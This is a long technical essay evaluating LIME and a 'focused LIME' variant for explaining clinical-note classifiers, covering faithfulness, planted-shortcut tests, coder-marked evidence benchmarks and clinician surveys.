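A clinician reading a list such as "___, no, and, ureteral" wants to know whether the evidence on it supports the prediction for one patient. An auditor, who might work for the hospital, the developer or a regulator, wants to know whether the model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a formatting mark.

Clinicians need explanations that are both plausible and faithful. An implausible explanation gives them nothing to weigh against the rest of the chart, and a plausible but unfaithful one may persuade them to accept a wrong prediction. Auditors need faithfulness above all, so even an absurd explanation is useful to them if it is accurate. A sensible explanation does harm if it hides a shortcut, which is a clue that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no medical connection with it.

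Chance errors also matter less to an auditor. A clinician who runs LIME once on the example note with 600 distinct words gets scores with a typical chance error of about 0.004 each. An auditor can average a word's score over many notes. Over 400 notes that contain the word, the chance error of the average falls by a factor of 20, to 0.0002. The auditor would need the scores from the regression on all the words, since LIME lists only ten by default. Averaging does not reduce systematic errors, such as those from text moving into the context window.

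### The words LIME ranked highest

In *Challenges*, Miok and colleagues collected LIME's ten top-ranked tokens from each of 20 kidney-stone summaries and charted the 20 most frequent. Underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your" were prominent. They then removed function words, trivial words and anything non-alphabetic, and charted what was left. "Pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder with a camera) and "ureteral" were prominent only in this second chart.

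A chart of this kind may make LIME look worse than it is. "And" occurs in almost every summary and can therefore appear on all 20 lists, while "cystoscopy" can appear only on the lists for patients whose notes mention one. Suppose every list had seven medical terms and three function words or punctuation marks. If ten function words and marks filled their 60 places evenly, each would appear six times, and if 100 medical terms filled their 140 places evenly, each would appear once or twice. The ten most frequent tokens would all be function words and marks, even though 70% of the places went to medical terms. The share of places that went to each kind of token would have been more informative, but Miok and colleagues don't report it.

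Chance in sampling is unlikely to explain a token that appears on the lists for several notes. If LIME picked ten of 600 words at random from each note, a word that occurs in all 20 notes would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of appearing on three or more lists. Such a token probably has a systematic advantage, which could come from LIME or from the classifier.

Miok and colleagues think the advantage comes from LIME. They write that uninformative tokens often get high scores because of their frequency or position in the text rather than their meaning. A count of top-ranked tokens can't establish this, because the count would be the same if the classifier did use those tokens.

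### Artefact or real reliance

LIME's scores are suspect because deleting a common word pulls more unseen text into the context window than deleting a rare one, and because the second regression can exaggerate the scores of the ten words LIME selects. Deleting every "no" can also turn a list of absent symptoms into a list of findings.

But the classifier may also have learned to use these tokens. "Your" with a capital letter most likely comes from the patient instructions at the end of the summary, which hospitals often assemble from templates. If urologists use one template after a routine stone removal and other departments use another, the wording indicates which department treated the patient, which may be related to length of stay. The underscores stand for names and other identifiers, and a longer stay probably involves more doctors and dates, and therefore more underscores. These are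 guesses about this dataset, but an auditor would want to check both. Notes in a working hospital contain the names themselves, so a classifier that relied on underscores would lose that clue once deployed.

Filtering the list LIME produces is risky for an auditor. Miok and colleagues warn that it may discard words that have meaning only as part of a phrase. It also removes any sign that the classifier relies on formatting, without changing the classifier. Some other methods instead restrict the deletions to salient terms from the start.

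The deletion test on the same number of summaries showed that LIME's top one or two words usually affected the prediction. It doesn't settle the matter, because Miok and colleagues didn't separate the medical terms from the marks and function words.

*An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) studied classifiers that assign diagnosis and procedure codes to discharge summaries. It found that explanations based on attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, often gave high scores to tokens with no letters or digits, such as brackets and asterisks. Such tokens made up 32.2% of the test summaries but 5.8% of the passages that professional coders had marked as evidence.

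Edin and colleagues suggest that the encoder uses these empty tokens to store information about other text. As a transformer processes a note, the numbers at each position come to describe the surrounding text as well as the token itself, so a bracket's position might hold information about a diagnosis a few words away. If underscores play this role in the kidney-stone classifier, deleting them could change the prediction even though they are not evidence themselves. An auditor who saw the change would wrongly conclude that the classifier had learned a quirk of the de-identification.

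At least for attention, high scores on empty tokens look more like a fault of the explanation than a sign of real evidence. Edin and colleagues trained the same classifier ten times, and in the models where attention put empty tokens in its top five more often, masking the top-ranked tokens lowered the prediction less. Setting the scores of empty tokens to zero also raised agreement with the coders from 36.5 to 40.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither result used LIME, and the first compares separately trained models, which Edin and colleagues warn against doing on a closely related deletion measure.

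### Planting a shortcut

One way to decide between these readings is to train a classifier to rely on a feature we planted. For the kidney-stone summaries, we could invent two meaningless marks, "qq7" and "zz4", that LIME would each treat as a single word. We add "qq7" to 90% of the long-stay training notes and 10% of the short-stay ones, so that it predicts the outcome. We add "zz4" to half of the notes in each class, which makes it unrelated to length of stay. Both marks should occur as often in a note as the underscores do, because the context-window effect depends on how much text disappears when LIME deletes a word. Then we train the classifier as usual.

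Before running LIME, we need to check that the classifier has learned the shortcut. We add "qq7" to held-out notes that lack it and measure how much the prediction changes. Suppose the probability of a long stay rises by 0.30 on average, while adding "zz4" has almost no effect. We then run LIME on held-out notes that contain both marks.

If LIME is faithful, "qq7" should rank near the top, and its score in the full regression should be about 0.30 if the mark adds the same amount whatever else the note contains. "zz4" should reach the top ten no more often than any other irrelevant word. If it appears more often, LIME gives high scores to frequent marks that the classifier ignores, and the underscores on the original lists are probably an artefact. If "qq7" is missing, LIME fails to detect a shortcut the classifier uses, which is a worse fault for an auditor because nothing on the list indicates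 a problem.

Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, in which LIME exposed the header word "Posting", was a natural version of this test, and an easy one because a single word stood out. A template is much harder to detect. Suppose a block of standard instructions has 40 distinct words that occur nowhere else, and any one of them is enough for the classifier to recognise the template and predict a short stay. By the formula for interchangeable words, each would score only about 0.0035 even if the template moved the prediction from 1 to 0, and less under LIME's default weights. That is no larger than the typical chance error, so the whole template could be missing from the list even though it decided the prediction. A thorough test should therefore plant a paragraph as well as a single mark.

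An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut can test it without LIME. For example, the auditor can check whether the kidney-stone classifier relies on underscores by replacing them with invented names and dates in a few hundred intact notes and comparing the predictions before and after. This takes two queries per note instead of 5,000, and the edited notes still read like notes. The auditor can test a template the same way by removing all of it, ideally with a control that removes an equally long passage from elsewhere. Unlike these tests, LIME can point auditors to shortcuts that nobody had thought of.

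All these checks are less reliable if the developer has something to hide, because a developer can build a model that misleads perturbation-based audits. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) cites research that showed this.

### A clinical model with known answers

Researchers can also test LIME on a model simple enough to read directly. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (Naylor, French and colleagues, 2021) tests it on a logistic regression that predicts death in hospital from MIMIC-III admission notes. The model multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a learned weight and adds up the results, so the true contribution of every word is known.

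Naylor and colleagues show a note on which SHAP's top words matched the true ones, except that SHAP listed "coumadin", a blood thinner, instead of a placeholder for any number. LIME's list shared only two words with the true one, "intubated" and "unrespons", a shortened form of "unresponsive". The researchers report a similar pattern for a second kind of readable model.

This result may not contradict Mardaoui and Garreau's proof that LIME ranks words correctly for linear models of this type, at least with equal weights and enough samples. Naylor and colleagues ran their comparison through a software library called *interpret* and probably used LIME's version for tables, which alters the TF-IDF values instead of deleting words from the text. That version would also have had to score a column for every word in the model's vocabulary, including the many that don't occur in the note. The result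 is a warning about using LIME on very large tables, but it may not apply to the text version, and one note is a small sample.

Their experiment is more informative about the measures people use to choose between explanations. One of these, infidelity, adds random noise to the numerical form of a note and checks how well the attributions predict the change in the model's output; lower values are better. Another, local Lipschitz, replaces about a tenth of the words with similar ones and measures how much the attributions change. Naylor and colleagues calculated both for LIME, SHAP and the true contributions.

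| Explanation of the logistic regression | Infidelity | Sensitivity to small edits |
|---|---|---|
| True contributions | 0.00192 | 1.84 |
| LIME | 0.00195 | 1.08 |
| SHAP | 0.00184 | 0.41 |

LIME's explanation and the true contributions have almost the same infidelity, although their top words barely overlap on the note shown. SHAP's approximation scores better on infidelity than the true contributions it approximates, a result that Naylor and colleagues call counterintuitive. The true contributions are also the most sensitive to small edits, so ranking the explanations by stability would put the correct one last. Auditors should trust a test with a known answer more than scores like these.

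An auditor with a say in the choice of model could ask for the logistic regression instead of BigBird, a transformer for long texts. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, BigBird gave the higher risk to the patient who died 83.6% of the time, and the logistic regression did so 81.1% of the time. Losing 2.5 percentage points may be worthwhile if nobody has to guess how the model reached its predictions.

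### What professional coders mark as evidence

The best available standard for a clinician judging an explanation is evidence that other professionals have marked, as coders did for the records that Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) released in *MDACE*. The marked passages average 2.18 tokens for the team that coded hospital stays and 1.96 for the team that coded doctors' fees, in documents of about 2,000 words, so a useful explanation has to pick out roughly one word in a thousand.

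There is usually more than one right way to mark the evidence for a code. The team that marked only as much evidence as it needed highlighted 13 passages per admission, or 1.2 for each code. The team that marked everything it could find highlighted 107, or 3.4 for each code. (The averages of 11.3 and 31.4 that Beckh and colleagues quote are numbers of codes, not passages.) When two coders on the same team worked separately on the same three charts, their agreement was only 0.53 for hospital stays and 0.24 for doctors' fees, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, partly because they had marked the same fact in different places. After discussion, agreement rose above 0.95. An explanation that highlights the second mention of hypertension may therefore be scored as wrong even though a coder would have accepted it.

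Edin and colleagues used these records to compare explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on a test set of 61 summaries. Their classifier was trained on tens of thousands of discharge summaries and accepted up to 6,000 tokens, enough to fit nearly every summary in full. In the table, precision is the percentage of highlighted tokens that the coders had also marked, recall is the percentage of the coders' tokens that the method highlighted, and F1 combines the two. The last column is the percentage of marked passages in which the method highlighted at least one token.

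| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Passages found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 38.5 | 39.9 | 55.3 |
| Attention | 37.7 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| LIME | 33.3 | 39.5 | 36.1 | 58.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 33.5 | 35.4 | 34.4 | 51.6 |
| Occlusion | 40.2 | 27.8 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| InputXGrad | 32.8 | 29.8 | 31.3 | 42.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 30.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 | 44.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 24.7 | 19.0 | 21.5 | 34.6 |

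Integrated Gradients, InputXGrad and DeepLIFT work backwards through the network to estimate how much each token influenced the output. AttInGrad, which Edin and colleagues introduced, multiplies the attention score by the InputXGrad score, so a token needs high scores on both. Occlusion hides one token at a time.

LIME did surprisingly well. It came close to attention, beat all three purely gradient-based methods on F1, and found at least one token in more of the marked passages than any other method in the table. Random scores got an F1 of 0.4. The small differences near the top mean little, since attention's F1 had a standard deviation of about five points over ten training runs, and Edin and colleagues tested LIME on only one trained model. KernelSHAP's last place may be due more to the cut-off between highlighted and unhighlighted tokens than to its scores, since it came first on a measure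 that covers every possible cut-off.

Occlusion had higher precision than LIME but much lower recall. We would expect this from the earlier arithmetic on interchangeable evidence, because hiding one of several mentions changes nothing, though other differences between the methods could also explain it.

These numbers suggest that length alone does not make LIME's scores meaningless. The summaries were as long as most discharge summaries, yet LIME's highlights overlapped with the coders' evidence about as well as those of methods that leave the text intact. The coding experiment differed from the kidney-stone experiment in several ways. The answer to a coding question often appears explicitly in the note, while no phrase in a summary states that the stay was longer than the median. The coding classifier was also trained on over a hundred times as many notes, and its context window was long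 enough to make cut-off text a minor problem. Any of these differences could explain why LIME highlighted medical evidence in the coding experiment and underscores in the kidney-stone experiment. Finding out which would require varying them one at a time.

The comparison is of limited use to auditors because Edin and colleagues tested LIME and KernelSHAP only for plausibility. For methods that needed less computation, they also masked up to 100 of the top-ranked tokens, one after another, and averaged the relative fall in the prediction. The average fall was 86% for AttInGrad, 82% for attention, 75% for InputXGrad and 3% for random scores. Without a figure for LIME, we can't rule out that its highlights matched what coders look for better than they matched what the classifier used.

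LIME was also slow. Explaining one summary with LIME and KernelSHAP took about 45 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, so Edin and colleagues tested only one model. Beckh and colleagues conclude that the two methods are unsuitable for medical coding because they need too much computing. A coder who reviews dozens of summaries a day can't wait that long, although an auditor who examines a few hundred notes once might be able to.

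### How close is close enough

Beckh and colleagues reasoned that an explanation is often good enough if it directs the coder to the right part of the note. They used AttInGrad, not LIME, on models from Edin and colleagues' study. With their best model, AttInGrad highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases. That model was trained with evidence marked by coders, which most hospitals don't have.

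Some explanations that shared no tokens with the marked evidence were still useful. Beckh and colleagues read through these explanations and found that about half had the same meaning as the evidence. The model had typically highlighted another mention of the same condition. The proportion is approximate because two authors with only basic medical knowledge did the check, and they ignored the surrounding context.

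Other highlights would interest an auditor more than a coder. The models highlighted "acyclovir", a drug that treats shingles, alongside "shingles", and "anxiety" alongside "depression". Like the ACE inhibitors in the earlier example, acyclovir is weak evidence for the diagnosis. If such a highlight is faithful, the auditor can next test the model on patients who take acyclovir for something else.

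Across 50 trained models, the classifier was more likely to have missed a code when AttInGrad highlighted only a few words for it. Edin and colleagues found that explanations agreed with the coders much better for codes the model had predicted correctly than for codes it had missed. A coder could treat very sparse highlighting as a reason to read the note more carefully, though nobody has shown that this pattern holds for LIME.

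All of this still requires a professional. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans* that an automatic coding system still needed expert coders, given the state of explanation methods, even though its predictions were more accurate than human coders'.

### What clinicians prefer

Agreement with marked text doesn't show whether clinicians find an explanation helpful. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States, of whom 78% were nurses and 9% doctors. A BERT-type classifier read the admission note and predicted whether an intensive care patient would die in hospital. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: words highlighted by LIME, words highlighted by attention, the three most similar past patients with the same outcome,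 and reasons GPT-4 wrote for and against the prediction.

Fifteen participants liked the written reasons best, 12 preferred LIME, and nobody put attention first. Fourteen said that LIME's highlights matched their own thinking, and one singled out "intubated" and "unresponsive" as good choices. Others complained that LIME marked irrelevant parts of the note or repeatedly highlighted the same word. Participants ranked similar patients last for daily use, but thought they increased trust more than LIME did because the cases gave them something to check.

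Hou and Wang screened the examples beforehand to exclude obviously wrong or irrelevant explanations, so these favorable results show how participants judged LIME at its best. They would not have seen a list headed by underscores. Their comments on attention suggest they might have objected to one, since 21 of the 32 complained that its highlights had little to do with the outcome, and several objected in particular to words like "of" and "with".

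The survey measured clinicians' opinions of the explanations but didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone notice a wrong prediction. This limitation matters most for the GPT-4 explanations, which clinicians preferred. GPT-4 received the note and the predicted outcome but had no access to the classifier, so it could give informed reasons for the prediction but couldn't show how the classifier reached it. If the classifier had relied on a formatting mark, GPT-4's explanation would still have cited the patient's age and the ventilator. A clinician might find those reasons useful as a second opinion on the patient, but an auditor could learn nothing from them about the classifier.

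## Restricting the deletions to salient clinical terms

One way to keep "and" and underscores off LIME's lists is never to delete them. In *TT-XAI*, Miok and colleagues do this with a version they call focused LIME. It selects a "focus set" of salient terms for each note and deletes only words from this set, so the rest of the note stays in every copy. They argue that this preserves grammar, keeps the classifier's outputs meaningful and concentrates the explanation on clinically relevant terms.

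### How focused LIME chooses its terms

The terms come from two existing programs. RaKUn finds keywords in any kind of document, and Med7 finds medication terms in clinical notes. The procedure has four steps:

1. RaKUn ranks the note's words and phrases, and focused LIME keeps the top 512.
2. Med7 adds the medication terms it finds, except for uninformative ones such as dosages and frequencies.
3. Focused LIME makes perturbed samples by deleting random terms from the combined list.
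4. It runs the classifier on each sample and fits a surrogate model with coefficients only for terms in the focus set.

*RaKUn* (Škrlj, Repar and Pollak, 2019) turns a document into a graph in which each distinct word is a point, with an arrow to each word that directly follows it. It merges words with similar spellings, then ranks the resulting points by load centrality, which is roughly the share of shortest paths between other points that pass through each one. In a kidney-stone summary, "pain" might follow "flank", "chest" and "abdominal", so many paths run through it. "Urosepsis", a dangerous infection that starts in the urinary tract, might occur only once, so few paths would run through it even if it explains the whole stay.

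Merging words with similar spellings is risky in medicine. Škrlj and colleagues note that "normal" and "abnormal" can map to the same keyword, which may be fine for indexing an article but not for a laboratory report. "Hypertension" (high blood pressure) and "hypotension" (low blood pressure) also differ by only two edits, the program's default threshold.

Miok and colleagues describe the original version of RaKUn but may have run a later one. They report a merge threshold of 1.1, an alpha of 0.3 and a minimum word length of 3, the same values as in the example that accompanies SkBlaz's code for *RaKUn 2.0*. In the original, alpha limits the number of spelling edits, so a value of 0.3 would make no sense. In version 2.0, alpha is a setting of PageRank, which ranks the points of a graph by how often a random walk along the arrows reaches them.

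The two versions rank words differently. Škrlj, Koloski and Pollak (2022), in *Retrieval-efficiency trade-off of Unsupervised Keyword Extraction*, describe how version 2.0 favours frequent words and multiplies each word's rank by its length. "Hydronephrosis", with 14 letters, therefore gets 3.5 times the boost of "pain". This suits medicine, where technical terms tend to be long, but it also boosts long ordinary words such as "appointment" and "instructions".

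Version 2.0 also joins neighbouring words into phrases. If two words occur a and c times, and occur together b times, the formula for whether to join them simplifies to

1 − 2b / (a + c)

The program joins the pair if the result is below the merge threshold. The result is always below 1, so a threshold of 1.1 joins practically every pair of neighbours, whether or not they form a concept. In the repository's example, which uses an article about artificial intelligence, one of the top phrases is "optimization inspired".

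The three-character minimum removes "no", but also "Cr" (creatinine), "MI" (heart attack) and "HD" (haemodialysis). The three underscores that replace a patient's name meet the minimum, so they could enter the focus set unless an earlier cleaning step removes them.

Neither version uses medical knowledge. In one collection of biomedical papers, 6% of the top ten phrases from version 2.0 matched the reference keywords, and in another, 43% did. Škrlj and colleagues did not test either version on clinical notes.

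In *Med7* (2020), Kormilitzin, Vaci and colleagues trained the model on clinical data, but only to recognise drug names, routes, frequencies, dosages, strengths, forms and durations. Their source dataset also had labels for adverse drug events and reasons for prescription, the two categories most likely to contain diseases and symptoms, but they left both out. A diagnosis, symptom or procedure can therefore enter the focus set only if RaKUn ranks it highly enough.

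Med7 should work well on the kidney-stone notes because it was trained on discharge summaries from the same hospital. It reached an F1 of 0.957 on 202 such summaries when partial matches counted. Its F1 fell to 0.762 on British mental health records and rose to 0.944 only after Kormilitzin and colleagues trained it further on a small sample of those records. Another hospital using focused LIME might also need to train Med7 further on a sample of its own notes.

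### One note, two versions of LIME

Take this invented note:

"Admitted with flank pain and fever. No chest pain. CT showed hydronephrosis and a ureteral stone. Started on ceftriaxone 1 g daily."

The note has 22 words, 20 of them distinct. RaKUn would keep nearly every longer word in a note this short, but suppose the focus set has only eight words: "flank", "pain", "fever", "chest", "hydronephrosis", "ureteral", "stone" and "ceftriaxone" (an antibiotic).

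Ordinary LIME, with the default sampling that Mardaoui and Garreau describe, draws a number from 1 to 20 and deletes that many distinct words. If it draws ten, the classifier might receive:

"Admitted flank fever. chest. CT hydronephrosis ureteral. Started ceftriaxone g."

Focused LIME draws a number from 1 to 8. If it draws four, the classifier might receive:

"Admitted with flank and fever. No chest. CT showed and a ureteral. Started on 1 g daily."

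The focused copy keeps 17 of the 22 words and the ordinary copy keeps 10, but neither is grammatical. Focused LIME removes the nouns and leaves the words that connected them, which produces "CT showed and a ureteral".

Now suppose a classifier starts from a 0.30 probability of a long stay and adds 0.20 for "hydronephrosis", 0.10 for "fever" and 0.30 for "and", a quirk of its training data. It gives the intact note 0.90, the ordinary copy 0.60 and the focused copy 0.70. Because each word adds a fixed amount, both versions of LIME recover the right scores for the words they delete:

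| | Ordinary LIME | Focused LIME |
|---|---|---|
| "and" | 0.30 | no score |
| "hydronephrosis" | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "fever" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| all other words | 0 | 0 or no score |
| surrogate's starting level | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A doctor would probably prefer the focused list, which contains only medical terms. The 0.30 that came from "and" is now part of the surrogate's starting level, which LIME leaves out of its word list.

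### Which problems the restriction solves

Focused LIME keeps function words off the list if the focus set excludes them. How much it reduces the damage to the text depends on the size of the focus set. The table shows the average number of distinct words deleted per copy, before weighting, from a note with 600 distinct words.

| Words LIME may delete | Deleted from the average copy | Share of the note's distinct words |
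|---|---|---|
| all 600 (ordinary LIME) | 300 | 50% |
| 480 | 240 | 40% |
| 150 | 75 | 13% |
| 50 | 25 | 4% |

With a limit of 512 phrases, the focus set could be close to the second row. If 120 of the 600 words are function words or shorter than three letters, the remaining 480 all fit within RaKUn's limit. The ranking then excludes nothing, and focused LIME becomes ordinary LIME with a filter for short and common words. The ranking matters more for the longest notes, which may have well over a thousand distinct words. Miok and colleagues don't report the size of their focus sets or the share of each note they covered.

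With a small focus set, Focused LIME would delete less text, so less unseen text would move into the context window, particularly because it never deletes words like "and" and "the". The inflation from LIME's second regression would also shrink. In the earlier toy example, a focus set of 150 words would lower each displayed word's score from about 0.07 to about 0.02, which is still ten times too high.

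Scoring fewer terms also takes fewer perturbed copies of the note. With 500 copies, ordinary LIME can't determine 600 scores, but it could estimate 150, each with a standard error of about 0.013 under the earlier assumptions. At the default of 5,000 copies, the gain is much smaller.

Restricting the deletions only partly prevents errors with negation. If every copy keeps "no", a whole list of absent symptoms after it can't become a list of findings. But "denies" is a longer word that RaKUn may well rank highly, and deleting it still turns "denies fever" into "fever". About 19% of the focused copies of the invented note lose "chest" but keep "pain", so "No chest pain" becomes "No pain", although the patient was admitted with pain.

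Restricting the deletions also doesn't stop "chronic", "kidney" and "disease" from splitting the credit for their phrase if LIME deletes them separately. RaKUn produces phrases, but Miok and colleagues don't say whether focused LIME deletes a phrase whole or word by word.

### The deletion test in *TT-XAI*

Miok and colleagues compared focused LIME with ordinary LIME by averaging each method's deletion curves over 20 long-stay notes that the classifier had labelled correctly. The area under the curve, where smaller is better, was 0.668 for focused LIME and 0.742 for ordinary LIME.

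If both lists explain the same classifier, a smaller area for the restricted list suggests that ordinary LIME ranked some ineffective words above effective ones. Ordinary LIME can delete every word that focused LIME can, so it could have put the same words at the top. The restricted list can also do worse. In the invented note, where the classifier relies on "and", removing the top three words gives an area of 0.68 for the restricted list and 0.53 for ordinary LIME.

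It isn't clear, however, that both lists explain the same classifier. *TT-XAI* trains one classifier on the original text and another on keywords, and never states plainly which one focused LIME explains. The paper's argument about preserving grammar makes sense only for the original text, so the more natural reading is that both lists explain the full-text classifier. But the labels on the deletion curves, "Original" and "Keywords + NER" (named-entity recognition, performed by Med7), closely resemble the labels for the two classifiers.

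The areas would not be comparable across two classifiers, because they depend on where each curve starts. Suppose one classifier's prediction starts at 0.70 on the intact notes and falls steadily to 0.64 as the top words are deleted, while another's falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.55. The first explanation would score better, with a lower area of 0.67 against 0.75, even though deleting its words hardly changed the prediction.

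Miok and colleagues also report no measure of uncertainty. With 20 notes, a difference of 0.074 is statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if the per-note differences between the two methods have a standard deviation below about 0.16. The actual standard deviation could easily be above or below that. The test also leaves out short stays and wrong predictions, although doctors most need a good explanation when the prediction is wrong.

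Focused LIME limits which words LIME can rank and also deletes less text from each copy, so even a reliable difference wouldn't show which change helped. To separate them, we could run ordinary LIME on all the words but cap the deletions at the number focused LIME makes. If the areas became equal, deleting fewer words would explain the result, and the keyword list would be unnecessary. Another control would delete words picked at random from the focus set. If this lowered the prediction nearly as much as deleting LIME's top-ranked words, the result would be mostly due to RaKUn's choice of words, with LIME's ranking adding little.

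### Why deletion curves are a weak judge

A more basic objection is that the test itself deletes words, so an explanation can have a small area because it highlights words whose removal disrupts the classifier, even if those words contributed little to the decision on the intact note.

Removing a few words from a long note leaves most of it intact, but the effect may differ between the two lists. Removing every "no" makes the patient appear sicker, which might raise the predicted probability of a long stay and make ordinary LIME look unfaithful. Removing "hydronephrosis" takes away a reason for a long stay and would probably lower that probability.

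Focused LIME may have another advantage if its copies lose fewer words, because they are then more like the lightly edited notes in the test. A test with a known answer, such as a planted shortcut, would avoid these problems.

### Two results that don't concern LIME

*TT-XAI* reports two other improvements that are easy to mistake for support for focused LIME. One comes from training the classifier, ModernBERT, on a string of RaKUn's keywords instead of the original notes. Miok and colleagues cut both inputs to the same number of tokens.

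| Tokens | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, keywords | F1, original | F1, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59% | 66% | 0.443 | 0.686 |
| 100 | 62% | 69% | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| 512 | 64% | 74% | 0.665 | 0.767 |
| 1,024 | 67% | 74% | 0.690 | 0.743 |

The keywords did better than the original text at every length. Miok and colleagues describe their F1 scores as macro-averages over long and short stays, but most of the scores exceed the accuracy, which is impossible for a macro-average over two classes. They are evidently F1 scores for long stays alone. Always answering "long" would then score about 0.70, higher than the original-text classifier at every length. The accuracies are easier to interpret, since always answering "long" is right only 53% of the time.

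The keywords may help by removing noise, as Miok and colleagues believe. They may also help because they come from the entire note, while the original input includes only the first 512 tokens of a text that often exceeds 6,000. The narrower gap at 1,024 tokens fits this second explanation. ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens, so training it on whole notes would have tested the explanation directly.

Either way, a more accurate classifier says nothing about whether focused LIME explains the original one better.

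The other improvement comes from a survey in which three medical specialists rated explanations of ten cases for clarity and clinical usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations that used the keywords averaged 3.15, and those that didn't averaged 2.58. The specialists read a large language model's reasoning about the patient, written from either the note alone or the note and its keywords, and never rated a LIME list. Like GPT-4 in Hou and Wang's survey, the model had no access to the classifier.

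Most of the difference comes from one person:

| | Note only | Note and keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 2.73 | 3.11 |
| Specialist 2 | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| Specialist 3 | 3.45 | 3.33 |

Without Specialist 2, the averages are 3.09 and 3.22. The keywords could also have influenced both versions, because another language model had access to them when it shortened each explanation to at most three bullet points before the specialists read it.

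### What a restricted list can't reveal

Focused LIME's most serious weakness, at least for an auditor, is that it can't detect when the classifier relies on words outside the focus set, because it never deletes them. In the invented note, "and" had a larger effect than any medical term, but it didn't appear in the focused list. A real classifier might rely on underscores, a particular department's template or two-letter abbreviations, and the list would still show only clinical terms.

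Excluding words from deletion can also change the scores of the words that can still be deleted. In the earlier example, the patient's note conveys kidney failure in five ways, any one of which is enough for the classifier. If one of them is a creatinine value that RaKUn leaves out, it stays in every copy, so the classifier always has enough evidence and the other four signs score zero. The list would omit kidney failure, even though the prediction depended on it.

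Restricting the deletions to salient terms sometimes helps. Suppose the classifier responds only to the full phrase "admit for observation". If "for" is never deleted, "admit" and "observation" each score 0.5 instead of 0.3 with equal weights.

Restricting the deletions also makes chance errors harder to notice. An irrelevant word on an ordinary list may be "and" or "Your", which looks suspicious, but on a focused list it is more likely to be "ceftriaxone" or "stone". Because focused LIME chooses only from clinical terms, its explanations look more plausible whether or not they are more faithful. Even ten words drawn at random from a good focus set would look like a reasonable explanation, so a doctor can no longer take a sensible list as a sign that LIME worked.

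An audit could run both the restricted and unrestricted versions. A clinician could look at the focused list, while an auditor compared it with the unrestricted one. This takes twice as many queries, which is practical for a few hundred notes, and it makes the excluded words visible again. But the unrestricted run still has all the faults that motivated the restriction. If it ranks "and" first, the auditor still has to test that word on intact notes. Both runs could also miss a template whose credit is spread over 40 words.

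The auditor can also run a check that needs only one query, by deleting every term in the focus set at once and running the classifier on the remaining text. In the invented note, the probability would be 0.60, twice the classifier's true starting level of 0.30. On a real note, the auditor could compare the result with the prediction for an empty note. A large gap would suggest that the classifier uses words outside the focus set. This would only be a hint, because a note without its medical terms is very unlike anything in the training data.

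The blind spot mostly disappears if the hospital uses the keyword classifier itself, which never receives the other words and so can't rely on them directly. Deletion should also do less damage, since a keyword list has no grammar to break and is still a keyword list when shortened. This seems a better use of RaKUn than restricting LIME on full notes, provided the classifier can do without the discarded context. For example, keeping "chest pain" but dropping the "no" before it would mislead the classifier before LIME started.

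### Filtering the list afterwards

A simpler way to keep unwanted words out of the list is to run ordinary LIME and hide them afterwards, as Miok and colleagues did for their second chart in *Challenges*. Knab and colleagues divide LIME into four stages: choosing the features, generating samples, fitting the surrogate and presenting the result. Hiding words changes only the last stage, whereas focused LIME changes the first and therefore all the later ones.

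Filtering the ordinary list and restricting the deletions give the same scores if the classifier adds a fixed amount for each word. In the invented note, hiding "and" from the ordinary list leaves "hydronephrosis" at 0.20 and "fever" at 0.10, as in the focused list. The scores differ when the classifier's response to a word depends on the rest of the text, because the filtered scores still come from badly damaged copies of the note.

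Filtering helps auditors because anyone can still look up the hidden scores. It works best on the regression that covers all the words. If LIME has already cut the list to ten words and seven are function words, filtering leaves only three.

*TT-XAI* doesn't compare focused LIME with a filtered list, although that is the most similar alternative and requires the least computation. If a filtered list did equally well in the deletion test, there would be little reason to prefer focused LIME, which never measures the effect of the other words.

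### Deleting by concept or by topic

Other researchers have used knowledge about language or medicine to decide which words LIME should delete together. *Ontology-based Interpretable Machine Learning for Textual Data* (Lai, Phan and colleagues, 2020) uses an ontology, a formal map of concepts and the relations between them. The method deletes two words as a pair if they belong to linked concepts and are close together in a sentence. In "smoke causes addiction and headache", it pairs "smoke" with "addiction" and "smoke" with "headache". It still deletes all other words individually, so it avoids focused LIME's blind spot but does little to reduce the damage.

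The method also looks for phrases that begin with words such as "no" or "not" and extends them to the right, as in "not get any help". In each sentence, it keeps the phrase that matters most to the prediction. A clinical version could keep "no chest pain" together, which neither ordinary nor focused LIME does.

Lai and colleagues tested the method on tweets about drug abuse, which average 12 words. Removing the words in its top explanation lowered the classifier's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points, compared with 15.0 points for removing the same number of LIME's top words. Matching the number of words is a sensible precaution, but *TT-XAI* doesn't mention doing so. The method also outperformed LIME on consumer complaints, which average 285 words, but the measure used there isn't neutral because it multiplies the fall in the prediction by the explanation's own coefficients.

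Neither test used clinical notes. Lai and colleagues built their ontologies partly by hand, with 506 terms for the tweets and 572 for the complaints. Medicine already has far larger vocabularies, such as SNOMED CT, so a clinical version would need less manual work, though it would still have to handle misspellings and local abbreviations.

A medical ontology is easier to use when the input is already a list of codes. *Towards Transparent Healthcare* describes Doctor XAI, which explains a model that predicts a patient's next visit from coded clinical history. Doctor XAI selects similar real patients, in some cases by how close their codes are in the ontology of diagnoses, and then makes small changes to their histories, which contain no sentences that the changes could break. Applying this method to notes would mean editing other patients' summaries, which may not contain the words that need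 explaining.

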